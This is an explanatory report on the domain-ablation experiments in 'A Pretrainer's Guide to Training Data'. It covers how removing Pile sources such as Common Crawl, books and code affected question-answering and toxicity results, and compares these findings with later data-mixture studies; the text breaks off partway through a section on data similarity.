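# Which Sources of Training Text Matter: The Domain Experiments in "A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data"

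## How the experiments removed one kind of text at a time

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Developers build the model in stages, starting with pretraining (*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, 2024). During pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to better predict each next token. Developers later finetune the model by training it further on a much smaller dataset for a particular task, such as answering questions.

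Developers have pretrained language models on very different mixtures of text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists the mixtures used for a number of well-known models. The text for OpenAI's GPT-3 was 82% web pages and 16% books. Half of the text for Google's PaLM was dialogue, a category that includes forums and social media, and 84% of the text for Meta's Galactica was academic. Some developers published nothing about how they chose their data, and others listed their procedures but rarely explained them or reported their effects. Developers assembling a new corpus therefore relied largely on precedent and a general sense that training text should be plentiful, varied and good.

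The study, the Guide for short, was an attempt to replace some of that feeling with measurement. Its eleven authors, from MIT, Cornell, Google Research and OpenAI, posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2023 and revised it that November. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) published the final version under the same title in the June 2024 proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Shayne Longpre led the project and did most of the coding. David Mimno of Cornell was one of six core contributors. In the preprint's appendix on contributions, the authors describe him as a primary advisor who supported the analysis, framing and writing, particularly the discussion of takeaways and recommendations. They credit other people with coding and running the experiments. The team also used the 28 models it trained from scratch to test the effects of the text's age and of filtering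 it for quality and toxicity.

### The Pile and its nine domains

Removing one kind of text at a time required a corpus already sorted by source. The experiments used the Pile, which the open research group EleutherAI released in 2020. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the corpus as about 825 GB of mostly English text from 22 sources. The group built it because most large models of the time drew most or all of their data from Common Crawl (CC), a public archive of crawled web pages, and they expected a more varied corpus to produce a more capable model.

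Gao and colleagues tested that expectation by training identical models of 1.3 billion parameters on 40 GB samples of the Pile and of two Common Crawl corpora. The model trained on the Pile was better at predicting unseen text from all 22 of the Pile's sources, as one would expect. On LAMBADA, a separate test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 50.1%, barely above the 49.7% for the model trained on filtered Common Crawl. Because the experiment compared whole corpora, it could not show which of the 22 sources accounted for the Pile model's advantage.

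Longpre and colleagues sorted the sources into nine groups, which they call domains, based on what a developer could decide to license or scrape more of. In the table below, the share of size is each domain's size divided by 825 GB, and the last column gives the percentage of the training data lost by removing that domain.

| Domain | Sources in the Pile | Size (GB) | Share of size | Share of data removed |
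| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC | Pile-CC, a filtered portion of Common Crawl | 227 | 27.5% | 26.9% |
| OpenWeb | OpenWebText2, web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts | 63 | 7.6% | 6.9% |
| Wikipedia | English Wikipedia | 6 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Books | Books3, BookCorpus2, Project Gutenberg | 118 | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| PubMed | PubMed Central, PubMed Abstracts | 109 | 13.2% | 14.9% |
| Academic | arXiv, PhilPapers, NIH ExPorter (grant abstracts) | 60 | 7.3% | 12.9% |
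| Code & Math | GitHub, Stack Exchange, DM Mathematics | 135 | 16.4% | 19.1% |
| Legal | FreeLaw (court opinions), USPTO Backgrounds (patents) | 74 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Social | Ubuntu IRC, EuroParl, Enron Emails, Hacker News, OpenSubtitles, YouTube Subtitles | 33 | 4.0% | 1.2% |

Some of the domain labels describe their contents only loosely. Stack Exchange sits under Code & Math, but its questions also cover topics such as gardening and Buddhism. Social includes the proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages. Books consists mostly of Books3, a copy of a private file-sharing collection that has since gone out of circulation. Longpre and colleagues call the partition subjective and point out that Wikipedia, Books and CC inevitably contain academic information too. Removing the Academic domain therefore takes out preprints and grant abstracts but leaves plenty of other text about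 science.

The last two columns of the table are badly inconsistent in places. Books makes up a seventh of the Pile by size, yet removing it took out only 6.9% of the data, while removing Academic, which is about half as large, took out 12.9%. Longpre and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy.

This is partly because the last column counts tokens, not bytes. English text has roughly four bytes per token, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026), but the ratio depends on the kind of text. Gao and colleagues found more bytes per token in Books3 and OpenWebText2, and fewer in arXiv papers, code and mathematics, where symbols break up into many small tokens. A gigabyte of arXiv papers therefore yields more tokens than a gigabyte of books.

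That effect is too small to halve the share of Books. At four bytes per token, 118 GB of books should come to about 30 billion tokens, but the authors' figures imply about 11 billion. The other possible explanation is that the authors removed repeated text (deduplication) before they counted. This would have had to delete nearly two thirds of the book text, and they do not report how much it deleted from each domain.

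Wikipedia has the opposite mismatch. Its 6 GB should give about 1.5 billion tokens, but the removed share implies more than 3 billion, and deduplication can't explain the excess because it only removes text. Repetition could explain it, since Gao and colleagues recommended three passes over Wikipedia for every pass over the whole corpus. But if Longpre and colleagues had applied all of the recommended weights, CC would have made up 18% of the data, not 27%. Some of the discrepancy has no published explanation. The token shares are still the ones to use, since they describe the text that the models trained on.

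### From corpus to score

Longpre and colleagues first deduplicated the corpus, removing near-identical documents with an approximate matching method that two of them, Katherine Lee and Daphne Ippolito, had helped develop. This left 157 billion tokens. They then made nine reduced copies of the corpus, each without one domain. The copies ranged from 155 billion tokens without Social down to 114 billion without CC.

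The researchers deliberately left the domains at their unequal sizes, arguing that this reflects reality because Wikipedia is finite while web pages and books are far more abundant. The removals therefore differ in amount as well as in kind. Dropping CC removed about 22 times as much text as dropping Social.

The authors pretrained a new model from scratch on each reduced copy. This is a domain ablation, a term borrowed from surgery for removing one part to learn what it did. They compared these nine models with a tenth, the full model, which they trained on the whole deduplicated Pile. All ten were Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with 1.5 billion parameters each. The authors trained each model only once.

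After pretraining alone, models of this size can continue a text but do not reliably answer questions. "A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" therefore finetuned all ten models on Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, for 50,000 steps of 128 examples each. During finetuning, the tokens of the question could draw on one another in both directions, whereas in pretraining each token could draw only on the tokens before it. Because Natural Questions was the only finetuning dataset, most of the later tests measure how well question-answering skill carries over to questions of a different kind.

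For those tests, the researchers took 27 datasets from two existing collections, MRQA and UnifiedQA. The number is a little uncertain, because an appendix has 30 and the list of test groups contains 26 different names. They chose question answering because many of its datasets share a format but differ in subject, which let them sort the tests into groups much as they had sorted the Pile.

The names of the groups are easy to misread:

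- Academic holds six datasets, mostly school science questions and reading exams. Nothing in it resembles a research preprint.
- BioMed holds four datasets, and three of them are school science sets that also count towards Academic. Only BioASQ consists of biomedical questions proper.
- Books is a single dataset, NarrativeQA, which asks about stories. The 2024 version leaves this group out of its main chart of results.
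- Wiki has eleven datasets and Web has seven, with four in common. One of the four is Natural Questions, on which the authors had finetuned the models.
- Common Sense has three datasets, which cover everyday physical and social reasoning among other things.
- Contrast Sets has three as well. Their makers took existing questions and altered them by hand to make them harder.

The Academic domain of the Pile has little in common with the Academic tests besides the name. The Wikipedia domain matches its tests better, since those questions come with Wikipedia text.

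The authors graded the answers with F1, a measure of the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of a reference answer. If P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that the model produced, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "Charles Darwin" and the model answers "Darwin". Then P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67, where a stricter measure would count the answer as wrong. (Longpre and colleagues list accuracy as the metric in their table of finetuning settings, but in describing the domain tests they specify average F1.)

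"A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" averages F1 within each group and reports every ablated model's score relative to the full model, whose score is therefore always zero. It does not specify whether a score of −5 means five points of F1 or five percent of the full model's F1. The second reading is probably right, because the paper's toxicity tests include raw scores next to the relative ones, and those relative scores are percentage changes.

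### What takes the place of the missing text

One might picture an ablated model as a model that has simply read less. The published settings suggest otherwise. Longpre and colleagues list 88,064 training steps for their 1.5-billion-parameter models. At each step the model processed 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens, which gives

$$88{,}064 \times 4{,}096 \times 512 \approx 185 \text{ billion tokens}$$

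The deduplicated Pile has 157 billion tokens, so the full model went through its corpus about 1.2 times. The corpus without CC has 114 billion tokens. If the model trained on it ran for the same number of steps, it went through that corpus about 1.6 times.

The mixture changes as well. Write $p_i$ for the share of the domain that is missing. If the training drew on the remaining domains in proportion to their size, the share of every other domain $j$ rose from $p_j$ to

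$$p_j' = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_i}$$

For CC, $p_i$ is 0.269, so removing it increased every other domain's share by a factor of about 1.37. Books went from 6.9% of the training text to 9.4%, and Code & Math from 19.1% to 26.1%. About 50 billion of the 185 billion tokens came from additional passes over the other eight domains instead of from Common Crawl. Removing Books or OpenWeb increased the other shares by only about 7%, and removing Social increased them by about 1%.

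All of this is an inference. "A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" gives one step count for the whole set of models, but it does not state that every ablated model trained for exactly that long or describe how the domains were sampled. If some sequences were not full, the total would be below 185 billion, though the ratios would stay the same.

If the inference holds, an ablation replaces the removed text with more text from the other domains and does not shorten training. The score of the model without Common Crawl then shows how Common Crawl compares with further passes over books, code, court opinions and the rest, not its value by itself. A model could also improve when it loses a domain, if the replacement text suits the tests better.

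## Which sources helped most, and at what cost

Removing Common Crawl lowered question-answering scores the most, and removing books came second. The table below gives the average change for each ablated model relative to the full model, as reported in the 2024 version of the paper by Longpre and colleagues. The last column, added for this report, divides each loss by the percentage of training tokens removed.

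| Domain removed | Share of data removed | Change in average score | Loss per percentage point removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC | 26.9% | −4.9 | 0.18 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.8 | 0.41 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| PubMed | 14.9% | −1.4 | 0.09 |
| Legal | 9.0% | −0.7 | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.4 | 0.19 |
| Code & Math | 19.1% | −0.2 | 0.01 |
| Academic | 12.9% | +0.2 | no loss |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.3 | no loss |

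These changes are probably percentages, though neither version of the paper confirms it. The averages differ between the versions by up to 0.2, probably because the 2024 version leaves out NarrativeQA, the only test about books. The paper's results for quality filters fit this explanation. The mildest filter has an average of +2.5 in the preprint's chart and +2.7 in the later one, and removing one test with a score of −2.2 from the average of 27 tests produces that change.

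This also suggests that the average is taken over individual datasets rather than the six test groups, whose mean for CC would be −5.5. The Wiki group, with eleven datasets, therefore carries much more weight than Common Sense, with three.

### Loss for the amount of text removed

Longpre and colleagues name CC, OpenWeb and Books as the domains with the strongest positive effects. PubMed ties with OpenWeb on the unadjusted averages, but removing PubMed took out more than twice as much text. The last column of the table adjusts for this. Removing book text lowered performance by about 0.41 for each percentage point of training data removed, roughly twice the drop for either kind of web page and more than four times the drop for PubMed. Code & Math made up almost a fifth of the training data, but removing it barely lowered performance, at least on tests that don't involve code.

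The calculation is crude. It treats every part of a domain as equally valuable, but the first billion tokens of web pages probably improved the model more than the thirtieth billion. CC is the largest domain, so this affects its average most. For the same reason, the figure for Books does not show how much a developer would gain by adding books to a corpus that already has some.

The figures are also less reliable for small domains. If chance moved an average score by 0.5, the figure for CC would change by only 0.02 and the figure for Books by 0.07, but Wikipedia's would change by 0.24. This is more than Wikipedia's whole figure of 0.19, so that figure means very little.

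The result for Books also depends on counting tokens, because its share of the Pile is twice as large by raw size as by tokens. Dividing by raw size gives about 0.20 for Books and 0.18 for both OpenWeb and CC, so its advantage nearly disappears. A developer who pays per book and then loses many books to deduplication might care more about the raw-size figures.

### Results on particular kinds of question

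The averages hide large differences between the test groups.

| Domain removed | Wiki | Web | BioMed | Academic | Common Sense | Contrast Sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC | −3.2 | −6.2 | −4.6 | −5.9 | −8.0 | −5.2 |
| Books | −3.5 | −6.3 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −6.5 | −4.4 |
| OpenWeb | −2.0 | −4.1 | −1.0 | +0.6 | −5.8 | −2.9 |
| PubMed | −0.3 | −3.0 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −5.9 | +3.9 |
| Legal | −2.7 | −2.9 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −2.6 | −0.4 |
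| Wikipedia | −1.3 | −5.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −4.4 | +7.2 |
| Code & Math | −0.5 | −3.1 | −1.2 | +1.2 | −5.8 | +4.4 |
| Academic | −0.3 | −2.5 | −0.9 | +2.2 | −1.1 | +4.3 |
| Social | −0.8 | −3.7 | +0.1 | +3.5 | −3.5 | +3.5 |

The clearest match between a source and a subject is in biomedicine. Removing PubMed lowered the BioMed score by 5.8, and no other removal except that of CC lowered it by more than 1.2. BioMed's three school science tests also count towards Academic, which fell by only 1.5, so most of the loss probably came from BioASQ, and the true effect on biomedical questions may be larger than 5.8.

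The Academic tests show the opposite pattern. Removing CC lowered scores by 5.9, while removing the Academic domain raised them by 2.2. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover so many topics that plenty of academic information remains without the academic sources. That is plausible, but passing a school science exam also doesn't require training on physics preprints. The result is good evidence that web pages help with school exams, but much weaker evidence that they can replace specialist text on specialist questions, and the PubMed result suggests otherwise.

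Wikipedia is a less convincing example of a source helping with its own kind of question. The authors cite it because removing it lowered scores on the Wiki tests by 1.3. But removing court opinions and patents lowered them by 2.7, and removing Books, CC or OpenWeb also lowered them more than removing Wikipedia did. Many of these questions come with the passage that contains the answer, so a model may not need to have trained on Wikipedia to answer them.

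Books had no visible benefit on NarrativeQA, the one test about books. In the preprint, Longpre and colleagues report that removing Books raised the score by 1.0, a result missing from the 2024 version. A change of 1.0 on a single dataset is too little to show that books make a model worse at answering questions about stories. The evidence that books help comes from other tests, mainly Web and Common Sense, where removing Books lowered the scores by 6.3 and 6.5.

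### One training run per model

Two models trained on the same text end up with different scores if their random starting values or the order of the documents differ. Longpre and colleagues trained each model once, so we can't tell from their results how much of any change is due to chance.

Chance seems to have affected the scores in the second table. Each of the nine removals lowered the Common Sense score and lowered the Web score by at least 2.5. Removing Social took out only 1.2% of the data and barely altered the rest of the mixture, yet it lowered Web by 3.7 and Common Sense by 3.5. The full model may have happened to score high on these two groups, which is a simpler explanation than every source, however small, contributing a few points to both. The groups also share a dataset, CommonsenseQA, and one lucky result for the full model there would make all nine ablated models look worse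 in both columns.

Another odd result is in the Contrast Sets column, where the score rose by 7.2 when the model was trained without Wikipedia, even though the three datasets are altered versions of tests in the paper's Wiki group. It's hard to think of a reason for this other than noise in a small group of tests.

A little algebra shows which comparisons are safest. Let $q_i$ be the score that the model without domain $i$ would get on average over many training runs, and $e_i$ the luck of its one actual run. Let $q_0$ and $e_0$ be the same quantities for the full model. If the changes are simple differences in score, the published change is

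$$d_i = (q_i - q_0) + (e_i - e_0)$$

The full model's luck, $e_0$, is part of all nine changes. It cancels out when one ablated model is compared with another:

$$d_i - d_j = (q_i - q_j) + (e_i - e_j)$$

If the changes are percentages, $e_0$ still slightly affects their scale but not their order, so the ranking of the removals is more reliable than the size of any one loss. For example, the model without CC scored 8.1 lower on the Academic tests than the model without the Academic domain, and chance variation in the full model's score could not have produced that gap. The scores of the two ablated models also vary by chance, though, so small gaps between them don't mean much either.

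Later studies that repeated training runs give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random starting values. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between runs, was 0.60 points on Natural Questions, 0.45 on TriviaQA, 0.55 on SocialIQA and 0.41 on PhysicalIQA. The domain experiments also used these four tests. Madaan, Singh and colleagues recommend trusting a difference between two datasets only if it exceeds the variation between such runs.

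Those models were much larger than the ones in the domain experiments, and the spread can be wider at scales closer to those experiments. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models three times on each of 25 corpora, varying both the starting values and the order of the data. For some corpora, the standard deviation reached 2 points of accuracy on most tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also reports large variation across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the variation remained substantial when the order of the data was fixed.

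The losses on Common Sense average 4.8 across the nine removals. A full model that scored high by chance could explain little of that loss by the first measure, but a good part of it by the second. Unlike either study, Longpre and colleagues finetuned their models on one dataset and tested them on others, which can add further noise.

Averages over many tests vary less than single results. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the researchers ran the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, on different text each time. The average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1, while the CommonsenseQA score alone ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. The three runs shared the first nine tenths of their training, so fully separate runs would vary more.

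On this evidence, CC's first place in the table of averages looks secure, since its average is 2.1 below that of Books and further below the rest. Books probably belongs in second place. The averages for the other seven domains are within 1.7 of one another, so their order could easily change in a second set of runs.

Longpre and colleagues justify the single runs by noting that they had 28 models to train and that each pretraining run takes a lot of computing and has an environmental impact. They chose the experiments in advance, "without the luxury of multiple rounds of reflection and repetition", and describe the outcome as the best balance they could find between resource use and reproducibility.

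This is a reasonable defence of not repeating every run, but a weaker one of repeating none. A second run of the full model would have added one run to 28 and improved all nine comparisons. There may also have been an option that needed less compute, although the evidence for it came two years after the preprint. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that the variation between separate runs closely tracks the variation among the last few saved copies of a model from a single run. Testing those copies requires no further pretraining. Each copy would have needed its own finetuning, but at the published settings that involves at most 3.3 billion tokens, less than 2% of the roughly 185 billion in a pretraining run.

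### Toxic text and the ability to recognize it

Books and web pages also contain insults, threats and explicit passages, so the researchers tested whether removing a domain changed how often a model produced toxic text and how well it recognized such text.

"A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" tested how well the models recognize toxic text by finetuning each one separately on three collections of labelled examples: Social Bias Frames, DynaHate and Toxigen. It then measured each model's AUC-ROC on four test sets, two of them from DynaHate. AUC-ROC is the probability that a model rates a random toxic example as more toxic than a random harmless one, so 50% amounts to guessing and 100% is perfect. The detection score in the table below is the average percentage change across the four tests.

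For the generation tests, the models continued prompts without any finetuning. Longpre and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts, a set of excerpts from web pages, and rated them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. They counted a rating of 0.5 or more as toxic. They reported the percentage of prompts that led to toxic text, presumably in at least one of the 25 continuations, separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. For a bias test, they sampled 50 continuations of each prompt mentioning a gender, race or religion, and measured the average percentage that were toxic. The generation score is the average percentage change across these three measures, so lower is better.

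| Domain removed | Detection score | Generation score | Toxic prompts (%) | Non-toxic prompts (%) | Bias test (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (full model) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.9 | 45.4 | 4.6 ± 0.7 |
| CC | −1.9 | −2.1 | 87.8 | 46.2 | 4.3 ± 0.6 |
| Books | −1.3 | −6.2 | 87.4 | 43.5 | 4.0 ± 0.8 |
| OpenWeb | −1.5 | −5.2 | 88.0 | 42.1 | 4.3 ± 0.6 |
| PubMed | −0.2 | −0.2 | 87.6 | 46.3 | 4.6 ± 0.7 |
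| Legal | −0.4 | +0.8 | 88.2 | 46.1 | 4.7 ± 0.8 |
| Wikipedia | −0.4 | +4.2 | 89.0 | 49.4 | 4.8 ± 0.6 |
| Code & Math | +0.2 | +0.6 | 87.6 | 46.5 | 4.7 ± 0.7 |
| Academic | 0.0 | −1.2 | 86.5 | 46.4 | 4.5 ± 0.7 |
| Social | +0.1 | +0.4 | 85.4 | 47.2 | 4.7 ± 0.8 |

The authors read this as a trade-off. Removing Books or OpenWeb reduced toxic generation the most, and removing CC reduced it a little, but the same three removals harmed detection the most. They connect this to their finding that books and web pages had the most text that the classifier labeled toxic. This is clearly true of Books, whose average toxicity rating was 3.5 times that of the Pile as a whole. But CC and OpenWeb were only 1.1 and 1.2 times the average, below Social at 1.6. Removing Social made almost no difference to either score, perhaps because it is very small.

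The generation scores are less reliable than they look. About two thirds of the improvement from removing Books comes from the bias test, where the rate fell from 4.6% (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 5.3) to 4.0% (3.2 to 4.8). These intervals overlap widely, and every other ablated model's interval on this test also overlaps with the full model's. Leaving out the bias test reduces the improvement for Books to about 3% and eliminates it for CC. OpenWeb keeps an improvement of about 4%, but the choice of prompts may matter here because RealToxicityPrompts comes from OpenWebText, a collection of the same kind of Reddit-linked pages as the removed domain.

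Two of the paper's tables give different scores for a model trained on the whole of C4, another corpus of web pages, which offers a rough idea of how much scores can vary when the training data stays the same. Longpre and colleagues do not explain whether these are two models or two rounds of testing. Applying their formula to the two sets of figures gives a difference of about 4.5% in toxic generation, nearly as large as the effect of removing OpenWeb, and almost all of it comes from the bias test. The difference in detection is about 0.2%. The detection losses of 1.3% to 1.9% are well above that, and well apart from the results for the other six domains, so they are more believable than the changes in toxic generation.

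Removing Wikipedia raised the generation score by 4.2, the largest change in the wrong direction. Most of the rise comes from non-toxic prompts, where the rate of toxic continuations went from 45.4% to 49.4%. Wikipedia has about half the profanity of the average Pile text, so some increase makes sense, but it made up only 2.1% of the training data. The baseline is also in doubt, because another table in the paper gives the full model's rate on the same prompts as 44.4%. With only one run of each model, the four-point rise could be a real effect of removing Wikipedia or the result of a run that happened to be unusually toxic.

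## Does the evidence support using varied data?

From these results, Longpre and colleagues argue that developers should train on text from as many sources as they can. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Broad sources were the most costly to lose. Common Crawl, Books and OpenWeb each cover many topics and styles.
2. Books and OpenWeb are modest in size, so sheer quantity can't explain why they mattered.
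3. Removing Common Crawl lowered scores on the Academic tests far more than removing the Academic domain did. Broad text can therefore matter more than specialist text even on a specialist test.
4. Developers should leave out no source, and should concentrate on collecting more web pages and books.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the Academic result arises because broad sources already contain much of the specialist material. They call this a hypothesis in the preprint and introduce it with "We speculate" in the 2024 version, but they don't test it in either. One test would be to remove the academic-looking pages from Common Crawl too, and see whether the Academic scores then fall. Their description of C4, another corpus drawn from Common Crawl, as a mix of news, legal text, Wikipedia and generic web pages gives the hypothesis some indirect support.

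The recommendation also changed between versions. The preprint's introduction advises developers to collect "more books and diverse web data" and to "generously include" sources less relevant to their tasks, while the 2024 introduction recommends "diverse, well-edited data." Both discussion sections still name web pages and books, and both advise against omitting any source for developers who want to do well on as many text tasks as possible. The 2024 discussion adds that the new text should be "high quality" and that assembling a diverse corpus takes time and expertise in many areas.

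The authors give no reason for the new wording, and their evidence supports it less well than the old wording. They removed books from a corpus and measured the loss, but they never compared well-edited text with badly edited text from the same source.

### Variety, quality and size

Common Crawl is both the broadest and largest domain in the Pile, so removing it can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of size. Books and OpenWeb provide better evidence for variety because removing either hurts performance more than removing several larger but narrower domains. But "A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" attributes their effect to "a combination of heterogeneity and quality", and its measures of both have problems.

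"A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" rated quality with a classifier trained to keep text resembling Wikipedia and books, so books were almost certain to score well. For variety, it reports that OpenWeb had the highest type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio tends to fall as documents get longer, so it is a poor measure of variety in a collection of books. The explanation of the Academic result depends on the number of topics, which neither measure counts.

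A later experiment dealt with the size problem. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose the training data for a family of small reasoning models at Meta. They also removed one dataset at a time and trained from scratch, but they drew equally from every dataset and repeated no example. They left out FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value), Wikipedia, arXiv, Stack Exchange, the code collection StarCoder and two mathematical collections.

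Instead of scoring answers, they measured how well each model predicted three sets of sample texts, covering code, mathematics and general knowledge. In slightly simplified notation, the effect of dataset $j$ on capability $c$ is

$$\Delta L_{j,c} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_c}\left[\ell(z;\theta_{-j}) - \ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Here $P_c$ is the set of sample texts for the capability, and $z$ is one text from it. The model trained on everything has parameters $\theta$, and the model trained without dataset $j$ has parameters $\theta_{-j}$. The loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the text, so a lower loss means better prediction. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of the difference over the sample texts.

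A positive difference means the model got worse without the dataset. For example, if the loss per token rose from 2.0 to 2.1, the difference would be 0.1, and the model trained without the dataset would typically give the correct token about 10% less probability.

Removing FineWeb-Edu hurt performance the most in all three areas, including code and mathematics. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of web text, which they compare to glue between the other domains. Since FineWeb-Edu had no advantage in quantity, this result is better evidence for broad text than the Common Crawl result in the Pile.

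It does not test variety alone, though. FineWeb-Edu is a heavily filtered selection of web pages, so its quality may explain some of the result. The sample texts may also have favoured FineWeb-Edu, because the researchers first removed any that its classifier did not rate as highly educational. They show the sizes of the effects only in a chart. The training runs may have been short, too. Their version of Wikipedia has 3.7 billion tokens, so equal shares of seven datasets without repetition would total only about 26 billion tokens.

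### Whether to leave anything out

The Pile results don't fully support the advice to omit no source. The models trained without Academic and without Social both averaged slightly higher than the full model. Longpre and colleagues name Code and Academic as exceptions, but removing Code & Math slightly lowered the average. Such small gains from single runs don't justify either dropping a source or including one.

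The best challenge to the recommendation comes from Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, a testbed for comparing training sets under fixed conditions. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28.8 billion tokens each. For each of four web corpora, they compared a model trained only on web text with one for which they replaced 33% of that text with curated sources (Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub).

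The core score in the table averages results on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The last column uses all 53 tasks in the testbed.

| Web corpus | Core score, web only | Core score, mixed | Change in core score | Change over 53 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| RedPajama's Common Crawl portion | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
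| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

Adding curated sources helped the three weaker corpora and harmed the strongest, DCLM-Baseline, which is the testbed's own selection from Common Crawl, made with a classifier that kept the top 10% of documents. The simplest explanation is that adding a source displaces other text. Wikipedia and books are an improvement on mediocre web pages but may not be on very good ones.

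This result is evidence against the idea that adding sources always improves a corpus. It is still compatible with the argument for varied text, because a selection from Common Crawl can cover an enormous range of topics. In the 2024 version of their paper, Longpre and colleagues predicted that their findings would carry over to newer corpora such as RefinedWeb and RedPajama, which have largely the same ingredients. On this test, the prediction held for both but failed for the better-filtered corpus.

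The same experiments suggest that careful editing may be a poor guide to which text is useful for training. With models of about 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues compared classifiers for choosing training text, each trained on different examples of good text. The classifier trained on instruction data and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations led to a core score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for one trained on Wikipedia and 37.5 for one trained on a mix of Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books. They also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in choosing training text.

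Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, reached the opposite conclusion about a web-only corpus. Their method ranks documents by a weighted combination of 25 quality scores. They used it to choose 30 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a corpus with seven sources, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They then repeated the selection using only SlimPajama's Common Crawl portion.

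The average score fell from 58.90 to 57.04 for general knowledge and from 45.41 to 42.63 for commonsense reasoning. Reading comprehension barely fell, from 31.55 to 31.35, and one of its two tests had the same score both times. The average over all eight tests fell from 47.0 to 45.2, still above the 43.8 for text picked at random from all seven sources. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that good data quality can't make up for a lack of domain diversity.

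The comparison has two weaknesses that the paper doesn't discuss. Restricting SlimPajama to Common Crawl also removed C4, a second web corpus derived from Common Crawl, along with the books, code, papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. Those other five sources make up only about a fifth of SlimPajama, which is 52.2% Common Crawl and 26.7% C4.

Selecting only from the Common Crawl portion also made the selection less strict. Choosing 30 billion tokens from the whole 627-billion-token corpus keeps about 5% of it, while choosing them from the Common Crawl portion keeps about 9%. Some of the loss could come from the lower-ranked documents this adds.

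The two studies may not contradict each other. They filtered their text differently, and about a third of the mixed corpus came from outside the web in one study, compared with about a fifth in the other. Li and colleagues also say they could not sufficiently explore variation between runs, and the differences in both studies are small enough for that variation to matter. On the whole, the DataComp-LM test is more informative because it repeats the comparison with four web corpora and shows when the result changes. The value of adding another source probably depends on what it replaces. Pile-CC dates from 2020, and its filtering probably was closer to that of the three weaker corpora. If so, the Pile results are weak evidence about a corpus with much better web text.

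### Code and specialist text

The question-answering tests required neither programming nor research-level knowledge, so a developer can't use them to judge whether it is safe to leave out code and academic papers.

Results differ on tests that cover code. When Zhao and colleagues removed StarCoder from the training data, their model became substantially worse at predicting code and somewhat worse at mathematics. To their surprise, code helped mathematics more than the web-based mathematics collection helped code. The specialist sources did little for general knowledge, however. In Li and colleagues' mixing test, web text alone did better, but they still added code and mathematics to the training data of their final 7-billion-parameter model so that it would be useful for those tasks.

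It is less clear whether code helps with ordinary language. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) combines data from many existing models with test runs of 460-million-parameter models, and estimates that 15–25% code is best for language tasks. Code & Math made up 19.1% of the Pile's tokens, within that range. If the estimate is right, removing Code & Math should have harmed the models in the domain experiments, but the average fell by only 0.2.

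The Common Sense tests are a possible exception, because the model without Code & Math scored 4.7 lower on them than the model without Academic. But there was only one run of each, so the difference could be due to chance.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. For models with a billion parameters, more code correlated with lower scores on two tests of physical common sense, HellaSwag (−0.94) and PhysicalIQA (−0.77), and more weakly with higher scores on SocialIQA (0.51) and CommonsenseQA (0.24). The paper suggests this is because code contains no descriptions of the physical world but may help with abstract logic.

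These correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a correlation of −0.94 could accompany a tiny drop in accuracy. If each correlation is based on only three mixtures, one that strong would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Every mixture had at least 25% code, so the experiment can't show what happens without any. Together, the two studies suggest that a moderate amount of code does little harm to language skills and may help some of them, and that large amounts are riskier.

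### Does the training text have to resemble the task?

If a model did best on tasks that resembled its training text, developers could choose sources by comparing them with the tasks they care about. Yauney, Reif and Mimno, who also worked on the domain experiments, tested this idea in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023). They compared the Pile and C4 with common tests, using models that other groups had trained on those corpora.

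They measured similarity in several ways:

- They compared how often pairs of adjacent tokens occur in the test and in the training corpus.
- They turned passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning (embeddings) and measured how close each test question came to its nearest neighbours in the entire corpus.
- They measured how predictable a language model found the question and the correct answer.

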